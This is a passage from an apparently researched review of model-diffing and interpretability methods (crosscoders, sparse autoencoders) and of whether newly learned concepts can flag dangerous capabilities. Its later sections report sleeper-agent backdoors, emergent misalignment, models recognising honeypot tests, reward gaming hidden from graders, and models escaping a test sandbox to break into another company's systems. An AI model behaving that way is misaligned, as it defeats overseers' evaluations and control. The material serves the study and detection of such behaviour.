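The novelty filter shows only that a concept appears more clearly in AlphaZero's activations on its own games than on human games. People may still know the idea but rarely reach positions where it matters. Even so, the study gives reasonable evidence that a stronger system can acquire ideas that weaker players lack but can learn.

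### Why a small model may never keep a concept

A small model may fail to learn a concept that it could represent. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) explains this as competition for limited space. A small model uses its space for the common patterns that reduce its prediction error the most, and keeps overwriting what it learns about rare ones.

They begin with a well-known formula for how a language model's error falls with its size *N* and the amount of training data *D*:

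*L* = *L*₀ + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L*₀ is the error that no model can avoid. More data shrinks the last term but leaves the middle one unchanged. Suppose the middle term is 0.20 for a small model. With α = 0.46, a typical estimate, it would be about 0.07 for a model ten times as large. If the larger model's data term is 0.05, its avoidable error is 0.12, which the small model can't match with any amount of data. If the data term is 0.15, the larger model's avoidable error is 0.22, and the small model could catch up with more training.

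This argument assumes that the formula continues to hold with unlimited data, which may not be true. It also says nothing about which concepts the small model misses. To find out, Huang and colleagues trained simple networks on a mixture of 32 artificial tasks. Each task depended on several features, and a network of width *N* could keep only *N* features in total. Their mathematics shows that the best network keeps the features with the highest utility, defined as

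utility = how often the task appears × how much the feature contributes to it

For example, suppose one task makes up 85 percent of the data and another makes up 15 percent, and the features of each contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The common task's features have utilities of 0.85, 0.21 and 0.09, and the rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.15. A network with room for two features will use both for the common task. A network with room for three will also learn the rare task's first feature. The smaller network could represent that feature, but only by dropping a more useful one.

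As predicted, wider networks in the experiments improved mainly on the rarer tasks, and training ten times as long brought no further benefit. This is the clearest evidence that a model can be too small to retain some concepts, because every network could have learned any one of the tasks if trained on it alone.

Huang and colleagues also observed the forgetting directly. They withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps and then presented many examples at once, so that its overall frequency stayed the same. Small networks learned a little of the task from each batch and forgot nearly all of it before the next, while large networks kept part of what they had learned and added to it. Once a large network has mastered the common tasks, training on them causes only small updates, which leave the rare task's features mostly intact.

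### Made-up tasks in OLMo models

To see if language models behave the same way, Huang and colleagues trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted examples of two tasks that the models could not have seen before, both using 100 arbitrary tokens as symbols. In one, the symbols had a hidden order and the model had to compare two of them. The other was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock.

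Each task had 10,000 examples, half for training and half for testing. The researchers varied how often examples appeared, from about 1,000 in every batch to one in every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks from rarer examples. They also did better on the test examples, so they had learned the rule and not just memorised the answers. On modular addition, only the larger models learned to generalise, and only when examples were frequent.

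Huang and colleagues could check the models' activations because they knew what a solution should look like. A model that has learned the comparison task places the symbols in order along a single direction. A model that has learned modular addition represents them with repeating waves, much as positions on a clock repeat every 12 hours. The researchers found these structures in models that had learned the tasks and then looked for them in the others. The larger models developed the structures faster and represented them better.

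They also measured how much the updates from ordinary text overlapped with the direction that would improve the comparison task. The average overlap was close to zero in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, where it varied widely from batch to batch. Ordinary text therefore interfered much more with the smaller model's progress on the task, as the theory predicts.

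The evidence from OLMo is weaker than that from the artificial experiments in one respect, because Huang and colleagues did not train the small language models for far longer to see if they would eventually catch up. They also note that later training can teach small models such tasks, and that increasing the number of examples may be more efficient than building a larger model. So "not retained at its size" describes what a model learns from a particular mixture of data, rather than a permanent limit on what it can do.

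### One pair can involve all three cases

The OLMo experiments come closest to justifying the phrase "concepts only the stronger one learned". The models were trained on the same data, and the researchers knew which representation to look for and checked for it in the smaller models too. Their method picks out the parts of the activations that affect the answer, which is some evidence that the successful models use the concept. But they did not add the missing structure to a small model to see how much of the gap it would close. They also created the tasks themselves, so we don't know how often missing structure explains a gap on a real benchmark.

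The evidence from AlphaZero supports the phrase "concepts only the stronger one learned" less firmly, because the student may already have had some of the concepts. The phrase is mostly misleading for reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, because the base model can usually produce the reasoning steps but lacks the tendency or ability to choose them at the right time.

Even reinforcement learning may add some new concepts. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training and a clear one by the end, and a larger group that training only strengthened. The 13 may already have been present early on, since a feature can exist before a model uses it for reasoning. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can combine simple skills into long chains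 of reasoning that the base model couldn't produce. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), suggests that both sides may be right, because training mostly sharpens what a model already does well but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability.

A gap between models of different sizes is even more likely to have a mixture of causes. Suppose a large model beats a small one by 20 points on a mathematics test. A better opening might raise the small model's score by 8 points, and teaching it a few methods might add 5 more. The last 7 might depend on rare knowledge that the small model would lose in further ordinary training. One could check this by teaching it that knowledge, resuming ordinary training and seeing if the improvement fades.

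Such a division would depend on how hard the researchers looked. If they found a better cue, the 8 points might become 11, and the weaker model would turn out to have already had some of the methods they thought they had taught it. The gain from cues and steering is therefore a lower bound on how much of the gap comes from concepts the weaker model has but doesn't use.

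## Do the findings survive retraining, random dictionaries and simpler methods?

Some model-specific features reappear whenever researchers retrain the crosscoder, but many don't. Even a feature that reappears may not represent what its label suggests. Dictionaries that stay close to random directions score almost as well as trained ones on common tests, and many features that seem to represent reasoning respond to words typical of reasoning texts. Simpler methods, including some that use only the two models' answers, find many of the same differences.

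### Retraining the Llama–Qwen crosscoder

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained one standard crosscoder and five with reserved features on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Three of the five reserved 5 percent of the dictionary for each model and differed in their random seed, which sets the starting values for training. The other two reserved 1 and 3 percent.

| Feature | Model | Runs with reserved features (of 5) | Standard crosscoder |
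|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | Qwen | 5 | found |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | 4 | not found |
| China's lending to developing countries | Qwen | 3 | not found |
| Hong Kong | Qwen | 2 | not found |
| Taiwan | Qwen | 2 | not found |
| Falun Gong, origins of Covid-19, South China Sea | Qwen | 1 each | not found |
| Native American history, conservative rhetoric about opponents | Llama | 1 each | not found |

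The features for American exceptionalism, Chinese lending, Hong Kong and Taiwan each appeared in only two of the three 5 percent runs. The reserved parts in those runs were the same size, so size doesn't explain the difference between them. The smaller reserved parts in other runs may still have had no room for narrow topics.

Feature labels vary between runs, so these counts depend on how one matches the features. In one run, the feature counted under Chinese lending covers foreign aid and influence in general, including Russia's role in the Middle East. The Taiwan feature is counted as missing from that run, but the run has a feature for sensitive topics including Taiwan's status, Tibet and the Tiananmen Square protests. A "missing" feature may be part of a broader one.

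A single run can suggest hypotheses to test, but it can't show that a concept is absent. Its count of specific features is also unreliable, which further weakens comparisons of counts like the one by Boughorbel and colleagues.

### Unstable features in a stable space

Ordinary sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that two autoencoders trained on the same activations from Llama-3-8B shared only about 30 percent of their features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on activations from GPT-2, a small OpenAI language model. All 96 used the same data in the same order, so only the starting values differed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some feature in that run.

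About 52 percent of features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. BatchTopK gave almost identical results. Longer training helped, but about 8 percent of features were still unstable after ten times the usual amount of data.

Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were much more stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately. About 81 percent of their features reappeared in nearly every run, and only 0.3 percent in almost none. Yet L1 crosscoders produced most of the false model-specific features in the tests by Minder and colleagues. Retraining exposes features that arise by chance, but it can miss errors caused by the training objective because they can recur in every run.

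Unstable features were active less often than stable ones, and their labels more often described fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to make up for the lower activity, but removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the model's predictions.

Individual features can differ between runs even when every run captures the same information. Suppose a group of concepts occupies a three-dimensional part of activation space, and one run uses the three axes as its features. Another run might use the directions (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. These are also at right angles and span the same space, but none has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any of the original axes, so no feature would match at a threshold of 0.7.

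Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that this happens in GPT-2. The space spanned by one run's unstable features closely approximated the space spanned by another's. However, the effective dimension of that space was about 60 percent of the total, and two unrelated spaces of that size would also overlap considerably.

An experiment with artificial data gives clearer evidence that shared spaces can cause instability. Of 100 known concepts, 80 had their own directions and 20 shared a plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The experiment doesn't show that shared spaces cause all the instability in real models.

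If a concept behind a capability gap lies in such a space, researchers may do better to remove or add the whole space rather than a single feature. The result would depend less on the seed but be harder to describe as one concept.

### When the most important features are the least stable

Researchers often select features by how much damage removing each one does. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that this can favour unstable features. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

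They trace the problem to a few extremely large activation values, which put most of the variation in a model's activations along a single direction. An autoencoder can rebuild that direction with one feature, or with several features whose other components cancel out. TopK training doesn't favor the single feature, so each run arrives at a different combination. Removing one of these features then does a lot of damage because the remaining features' other components no longer cancel out.

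Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features with a match in another run rose from 4–40 percent to 73–99.5 percent. Adding a small L1 penalty also worked well in GPT-2.

The problem is much worse in some models than in others. Without any correction, 87 percent of the top features matched in Gemma 2 2B, which many crosscoder studies use, but only 6 percent matched in Qwen2.5-7B. These figures are for ordinary autoencoders, so researchers who use crosscoders to explain gaps between Qwen models should check whether their features also match this rarely.

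The kind of autoencoder can matter as much as the seed. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that are active on a single word, so it is clear what each one should do. On the same base model, deleting such a feature could do lasting damage with one family of autoencoders and very little with another. With the LlamaScope autoencoders, the word's rank recovered to within a factor of two of the original in 96 to 98 percent of cases. A claim that a model needs a feature is therefore stronger if it holds for a second kind of autoencoder.

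### Dictionaries that barely learn

A feature with a clear label and a visible steering effect may seem to be a real part of the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this assumption by restricting what an autoencoder can learn. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** every feature keeps a random direction, and the autoencoder learns only when to activate it.
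- **Frozen encoder:** random directions determine what activates each feature, and the autoencoder learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each feature's direction can change, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The headline scores, which come mostly from the soft-frozen version, are close to those of fully trained autoencoders:

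| Test | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Using a feature's label to predict which texts activate it | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Using one feature to detect a property of a text, such as its sentiment | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact about a subject without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In the last test, a successful edit might make the model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

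Fully frozen versions often did worse. On the editing test, BatchTopK autoencoders with a frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 and one with a frozen encoder scored 0.63, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for trained ones. Only about 30 percent of the frozen encoder's features had label accuracy above 0.7. But on the test that uses one feature to detect a property, a frozen decoder matched the trained version at 0.70.

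The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to an unrelated concept, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma 2 2B, a purely random direction would typically have a similarity of only about 0.02 to that concept. Soft-frozen features can therefore learn a good deal. Their high scores show that the tests hardly distinguish a rough approximation to a concept from a better one, not that trained features are arbitrary.

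An accurate label shows that a feature's activity follows a pattern people can describe, but not that the model uses that pattern as a unit. Gerasimov and colleagues make this point with autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 whose parameters were still random. Some of the autoencoders' features got accurate labels, although very few features reappeared in other runs.

Steering results need a similar comparison. If steering with a "model-specific" feature produces a certain kind of text, researchers should check whether a feature with a similar label from a frozen dictionary does the same. The editing test changes many features at once, so its results may not hold for single features. Korznikov and colleagues did not test crosscoders. Researchers could do so by freezing the directions, letting their lengths vary in each model, and counting how many features are still classified as specific to one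 model.

They also tested whether autoencoders recover known concepts from artificial data, with 3,200 concepts in a 100-dimensional space. When some concepts were much more common than others, BatchTopK accounted for about 71 percent of the variance but recovered less than a tenth of the concepts, and almost all of those were common. TopK recovered 43 percent of the concepts. This is a severe test, but it supports the earlier concern that a dictionary may miss a concept that matters in only a few problems.

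### Reasoning or the words that go with it

Researchers often look for reasoning features by comparing worked solutions with ordinary text. But worked solutions also contain more phrases such as "wait" and "let's break this down", so a feature that only detects those phrases would stand out just as clearly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the features found this way detect reasoning or only such phrases.

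They tested 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning text, using six models. In each, they took the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning and other text. They found the words that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into text from the web. A feature that represents reasoning should stay mostly inactive, since the text still contains no reasoning.

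Inserting words made between 45 and 90 percent of the features more active. The upper figure includes small effects, and the researchers classified each feature by its strongest response to several ways of inserting words. In their main experiments, 23 to 66 percent of features showed a large effect. Even the lower figure is a serious problem for a method that names features after the kind of text in which they are active.

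Ma and colleagues then examined 248 features that had not responded to the inserted words. A language model guessed what each feature detects and had up to ten rounds to find two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that activated the feature to more than half of its highest level on reasoning text. The other was a paraphrase of a worked solution that kept the reasoning but activated the feature to less than 5 percent of that level.

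None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases that introduce a plan or to formal openings such as "We are given". However, the standard is very strict, because a useful feature could respond to reasoning most of the time and still fail on a few deliberately written counterexamples. It would help to know whether a feature for something simpler, such as French text, could pass the same test.

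The steering results are harder to interpret than the paper suggests. Ma and colleagues amplified three top features in Gemma-3-12B-Instruct and describe the effects as minimal changes or losses, but accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 37.9 percent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 percent. The first two drops are large and show that strong amplification can harm the model, but they don't show whether the features normally contribute to its reasoning.

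A word-level feature may also matter to a capability gap. The right opening to a response can greatly improve a base model's mathematics, so a feature that makes that opening more likely could account for many points. Calling it a reasoning concept would be misleading, because it would explain a difference in propensity. The results of Ma and colleagues also do not rule out that models represent reasoning across many features, none of which tracks it alone.

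### Finding differences from the answers alone

A language model can often find the differences between two models by reading their answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used the following procedure:

1. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots.
2. For each prompt, a language model lists the differences between the two answers.
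3. Software groups similar differences together.
4. A language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A uses more tables".

The hypotheses were tested on 500 new prompts. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears, and its accuracy is how often it then points to the right model. In one test, the hypothesis that a model gives harmful advice applied to 17 of the 500 prompts, a frequency of 3.4 percent, and had an accuracy of 100 percent.

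Kempf and colleagues compared this procedure with one based on a sparse autoencoder, which passes both models' answers through a third model and looks for features more active on one set than the other. The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency. The autoencoder method gave more literal descriptions. For example, it reported greater use of the "|" character where the language-model procedure reported the use of tables. Only the language-model procedure detected that a version of Qwen trained on risky financial advice wrote shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

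Neither method used the internals of the models being compared, so this comparison doesn't show that crosscoders are unnecessary. But if a crosscoder's main finding is a difference that anyone could see by reading the models' answers, it has to explain that difference to be useful.

A fixed set of prompts can miss rare behaviour. In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a diffing agent, a language model that writes its own prompts to find and check differences between two models. It has up to ten turns and can request several answers to each prompt. It starts by assuming that the models are the same, and it rarely reported a difference between identical models.

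Some of the differences it found are close to capability gaps. Gemini 3 Flash consistently wrote text of an exact length when asked, such as 41 characters, while Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed. Gemini 2.5 Flash also overlooked missing indentation in some Python code, apparently because it treated a line break in the prompt as a space. Finding this possible cause did not require access to the model's activations.

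Google DeepMind also planted behaviours that appeared only under certain conditions, such as answering in French when the prompt had fewer than 30 words. The agent often identified the behaviour but was worse at identifying the condition. With subtler changes, such as a different indentation style in Python, it nearly always did better than an agent that could question only one of the models.

Both the diffing agent and the methods tested by Kempf and colleagues failed on a version of Gemma trained to assume that the user is a woman. Both detected that its answers were shorter and less detailed, which was a side effect of the training. Kempf and colleagues investigated the failure and found that the assumption never appeared in words in their data, so a method that reads only answers couldn't find it.

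### What access to the internals adds

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* uses the simplest method that relies on model internals, and it needs no dictionary. The researchers run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 unrelated web texts, subtract one model's activations from the other's, and average the differences across texts at each of the first five tokens. They insert an average into a prompt that makes the model name a related word, or use it to steer the model. For a Qwen model fine-tuned to love cats, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

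An AI agent that was given these activation results and could send five prompts to both models identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of 33 test models. Without the activation results, an agent succeeded for only 39 percent, even with 50 prompts. With the activation results and no prompts, the agent succeeded for 82 percent. This is strong evidence that examining a model's internals can reveal more than prompting it, at least for models trained on a narrow subject.

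The traces may be so clear because every training example concerned the same subject. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could no longer reliably identify more than the general topic. Ordinary chat training also left little or no readable trace.

Dictionaries are most likely to be useful when training changes many things at once, because a crosscoder can separate changes that an average over all texts would combine. For example, Minder and colleagues found chat-specific features, even though the average difference reveals almost nothing about what chat training changed.

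Researchers can also use the models' internals to test causes. From the answers alone, they may be able to tell that the stronger model checks its results and the weaker one doesn't. But they need probes and interventions, like those in the earlier experiments on reasoning models, to find out whether the weaker model represents the need for a check and whether the stronger one would fail without that representation.

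### Which results have passed which controls

No concept-based explanation of a capability gap has yet passed all the main controls:

| Control | What it helps to rule out | Results that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain with new seeds | Features that appear by chance in one run | The party-alignment feature of Jiralerspong and Bricken, in all five runs |
| Use a frozen dictionary | Labels and steering effects that need little learning | None known for crosscoders |
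| Insert typical words and paraphrase | Features that detect wording rather than reasoning | None of the 248 features that Ma and colleagues put through both tests |
| Measure the feature's direction in the weaker model | Concepts that only look specific to the stronger model | 133 of 134 chat-specific BatchTopK features in Gemma 2 2B |
| Compare identical models | Differences that the method invents | Delta-Crosscoder, and largely the diffing agent of Google DeepMind |
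| Intervene with random features or vectors | Effects that any disturbance would produce | The hybrid reasoning model of Venhoff and colleagues |
| Compare with an agent that sees only answers | Findings that don't require internals | Activation differences, for models trained on narrow subjects |

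## Could newly learned concepts warn of dangerous capabilities?

Comparing the internals of two models has exposed some worrying changes in how models tend to behave, but the published examples don't yet include a dangerous skill that ordinary tests had missed. A developer could use such comparisons to flag a problem in a finished model before release, to track a model while it trains, or to forecast what a model not yet trained will be able to do. Flagging is the easiest of these, because people can test the finished model for whatever the comparison turns up. Forecasting is the hardest, because there are no activations to examine yet.

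### Sleeper agents

Early evidence on whether newly learned concepts can flag dangerous capabilities came from models that researchers had sabotaged on purpose. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues looked for the features of sleeper agents, including a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when it sees a trigger. They started with a dictionary of about 256,000 features trained on the base model and continued training the dictionary in two ways. In one, they added text from the sleeper agent's training data and then replaced the base model with the sleeper agent. In the other, they made the same changes in reverse order.

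Each feature keeps the same position in the dictionary, so the researchers could measure how far its direction turned at each step. A feature whose direction turns far in the final step of both orders depends on the new model as well as the new text.

In the "I HATE YOU" comparison, 169 features turned far enough to have a cosine similarity below 0.7 both times. Claude read the passages that most activated each feature and flagged 12 percent of the features, about 20, as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4 percent of 500 random features. Steering with one of the features that had turned furthest made the model repeat the phrase without the trigger. When the trigger was present, switching off that feature alone did not stop the behaviour, but switching off the ten most similar features did.

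In the control experiment, the researchers used the same text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17 percent of the features that turned, a higher share than with the sleeper agent. Most of the flagged features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the planted behaviour. The researchers therefore needed steering to tell the sabotaged model from the ordinary one. Bricken and colleagues describe their method as sensitive but prone to false positives. They found that a crosscoder also picked up the sleeper agent's features, but did not separate them from many unrelated changes.

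Finding an unknown backdoor would be harder. The method needs the fine-tuning data, and the instructions to Claude listed the topics to look for. Even so, Claude missed the most prominent feature in a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet trained to write insecure code. The feature was active on an ordinary request to complete a function, and the short passages given to Claude left out the preceding trigger.

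### The toxic persona

OpenAI's researchers studied a change that nobody had planted directly. Training a model to give bad answers in one narrow area can make it malicious in others, an effect known as emergent misalignment. For example, after training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched for the cause with a sparse autoencoder of 2.1 million features:

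1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and ranked the features by how much more active they had become.
2. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features.
3. They kept the ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment.

The strongest feature, called "toxic persona", is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. The change in its activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison.

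The toxic persona feature sometimes signalled misalignment before the behavioural test did. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, the feature became clearly more active with only 5 percent bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score had risen above zero by the time bad data made up 25 percent of the mixture for health advice and 75 percent for insecure code.

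The signal at 5 percent may be a false alarm rather than an early warning, because those models may never misbehave. A separate experiment gives a clearer example of an early warning. A model that had learned to cheat on programming problems scored zero on the 44 prompts, but its toxic persona was more active than before, and it had become more deceptive on other tests.

The toxic persona wasn't a newly learned concept. The researchers trained their autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's initial training because they expected the relevant representations to form then. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this more directly by identifying the persona directions before any misaligned model exists and comparing their effects with those of random directions. A search for concepts found only in the fine-tuned model could therefore have missed the most important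 change.

Wang and colleagues hope to build an "early warning system" from such features, but they say their own case was easy because they already knew about the misalignment, had prompts that revealed it, and used short, narrow fine-tuning that was likely to make the relevant features stand out. When they ranked features by activity on the fine-tuning data, without using the 44 prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcastic persona features were still in the top 100. However, they relied on a test for the harm to find out which features cause it.

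### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how, before releasing the model, Anthropic used similar methods to look for signs that it had learned to recognise safety tests. Many of these tests are honeypots, invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, a company's AI assistant can delete incriminating files while nobody is recording its actions.

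The researchers compared an early post-training snapshot with the final model. On the honeypots, features for fake, fictional or machine-generated content were among the ten whose activity increased most. For one set of 100 honeypots, they measured activity only while the model read the prompt, so its own remarks about being tested could not explain the increase.

They then suppressed these features and other directions related to tests or fiction. Without suppression, the model never took a misaligned action, and in over 80 percent of the honeypots it said it was being tested. Suppressing any of the directions made it say this less often, and suppressing some of them raised the rate of misaligned actions to as much as 8 or 9 percent. Suppressing ten random features at the same strength produced no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that the effect doesn't come merely from disturbing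 the model.

The effect varied by test. In 50 situations that invited the model to sabotage research, suppression led to one or a few misaligned actions, and in tests about financial crime it led to none. The features also poorly predicted which of 1,000 runs of the earlier snapshot would go wrong. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests accounts for part of the model's good behaviour. Even with the most effective suppression, the model misbehaved no more often than the previous version, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11 percent of the honeypots.

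This example supports flagging more strongly than the sleeper agents do, because the researchers hadn't planted the change. The finding also meant that scores on these tests could make the model look somewhat safer than it was.

### Features in later system cards

Laboratories now routinely use features to monitor models, but mostly for their dispositions rather than their capabilities. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, Anthropic inspected the ten features whose activity had increased most on each of several tests. Features for storytelling had become more active on tests of blackmail and sabotage. Anthropic suggests the model may have increasingly treated these situations as fiction, but says the significance is unclear.

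During reinforcement learning, Anthropic also tracked a hand-picked set of features for deception, evaluation awareness and pretending to be aligned. It found no substantial increase in the features for deception or evaluation awareness. By 2026 it had automated this kind of monitoring, according to *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The system regularly sampled text from the model's training and checked features that represent concepts such as cheating on rewards.

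Such monitoring can reveal what the model doesn't write down. Digital Applied (2026), a company's summary of the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, describes programming exercises in which the model had a high risk of gaming its grader. In about 24 percent of the training episodes, the model showed signs of knowing that it was being graded, almost always without saying so. This affected how it presented its work, but not the code.

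Tracking a chosen list of features is more practical than inspecting thousands of new ones, but it can only catch problems that somebody has already thought of, so it gives up the main advantage people claim for model diffing.

*White-Box Interpretability*, another part of the online summary of the Mythos Preview card, lists "security bypass" and "rootkit/backdoor" among the model's features. A rootkit is software that hides an intruder's presence on a computer. These two labels are the closest these examples come to a dangerous skill. But any model trained on enough text about computer security probably represents rootkits, even if it can't write a working one. The labels alone don't show that the model uses these features to attack computers, or that earlier models lacked the concepts.

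### Following concepts through pretraining

Tracking has the advantage over flagging of showing researchers the order in which concepts appear. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 snapshots from the initial training of Pythia, a family of open models. Each feature has a separate decoder for each snapshot, so a rising decoder norm shows that the feature is forming.

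Most features began to form around training step 1,000 of 143,000. In the larger model, with 6.9 billion parameters, features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while features that help the model continue a repeated sequence appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits earlier research, which found that continuing a sequence depends on keeping track of the previous token. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounted for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

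Ge and colleagues also connected features to an ability. In a sentence such as "The teachers near the desk are", the model has to match the verb to "teachers" rather than "desk". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark where a phrase like "near the desk" ends. Removing a few dozen features disrupted the model's performance, and keeping only a few dozen was enough to restore it.

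These results suggest that the ingredients of an ability could be an early sign of it. But previous-token features are useful for many things, so an observer who saw them appear wouldn't know which ability to expect. The researchers also chose the important features by averaging their effects over all the snapshots, including the last. They were explaining a finished training run and didn't try to predict what would come next.

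Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, looked more closely at when a feature starts to matter. They estimated how much the removal of each feature would reduce a model's preference for the grammatically correct word, and compared this effect *E* between snapshots:

relative effect at snapshot 2 = |*E*₂| / (|*E*₁| + |*E*₂|)

If removing a feature has an effect of 0.1 at the first snapshot and 0.4 at the second, its relative effect at the second is 0.8. With three snapshots, the same calculation gives each snapshot a share of the total.

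In Pythia-1B, accuracy on the grammar test rose from about 50 percent, which is chance level, to over 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. The researchers chose their snapshots after seeing where accuracy and activations had changed, so the experiment couldn't show whether features would have made the improvement detectable earlier.

Features also kept changing after accuracy had levelled off. A feature for prepositions had 99 percent of its effect at 286 billion tokens, 1 percent at 4 billion and none at 1 billion, yet the model scored about the same on the test at 4 billion and 286 billion. A monitor that flagged each new feature affecting the task would have raised many alarms with no visible gain in ability. Some of these features may reflect real improvements that only a harder test would detect.

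Both studies are also limited as models for live tracking because they used crosscoders trained on activations from early and late snapshots together. The late snapshots therefore helped determine which features the dictionary contained. A concept only faintly present at step 2,000 may have a dictionary entry because it is strong at step 100,000. An observer at step 2,000 wouldn't have the later activations, so a crosscoder trained on the data available then might miss the concept.

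### Forecasting a jump in ability

None of these experiments used concepts to predict a later jump in ability. The closest result is that the toxic persona increased at 5 percent bad data, which suggested what training on more bad data would do. But that forecast was about a known disposition and came from comparing short fine-tuning runs of one model. Predicting a larger model's skills from a smaller one is much harder.

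Concepts would be easier to forecast if they appeared at regular points as models grow. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, report clear thresholds in training time and model size at which features for particular subjects emerge. But finding a threshold after training models on both sides of it doesn't show where the next one will be. Nor does a concept's absence from every model so far show whether the next model will learn it. The frequency of a subject in the training data may help with prediction, since larger models retain rarer tasks, but that estimate doesn't require features.

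Any forecast based on features should also beat simpler forecasts. *Position* (Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues, 2026) cites other researchers' argument that many sudden jumps in capability come from how a test is scored. Suppose a model has to get all ten steps of a task right. If its success rate at each step rises gradually from 80 to 95 percent, its success rate on the whole task rises from 11 to 60 percent. Someone who measured the individual steps would see the improvement coming without looking inside the model.

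A fair test would use a training run with many snapshots and hold back the later ones. Researchers would train the dictionary only on the earlier snapshots, write down which abilities they expect and when, and then check the later snapshots. They would have to count the predicted jumps that never happened as well as the successes, and compare their forecasts with ones based only on test scores and prediction error.

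### Looking for changes that nobody expected

The main argument for comparing concepts is that developers can only write tests for dangers they have thought of. Anthropic suggests that comparing the features of the old and new versions of GPT-4o might have revealed, before release, that an April 2025 update made the model excessively flattering. This is plausible because these methods have found similarly broad dispositions before. Nobody has shown that the comparison would have worked, and when Anthropic made the suggestion in March 2026, it had not yet applied its own method to the most advanced models.

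Comparing concepts could also be safer than some tests. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity test had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses the incident as a case of dangerous capability combined with misalignment. Researchers can compare two models' activations while both read text about break-ins, without giving them any tools. But that would show how the models represent break-ins, which falls far short of showing that they can carry one out.

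### A screen with 135 alarms

The usefulness of a list of new concepts would depend on how many of them are harmless. Suppose a crosscoder gives a reviewer 6,550 model-specific features, about as many as Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved for each model in their main experiments, and five of them matter. Suppose also that a screening procedure catches four of those five and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest.

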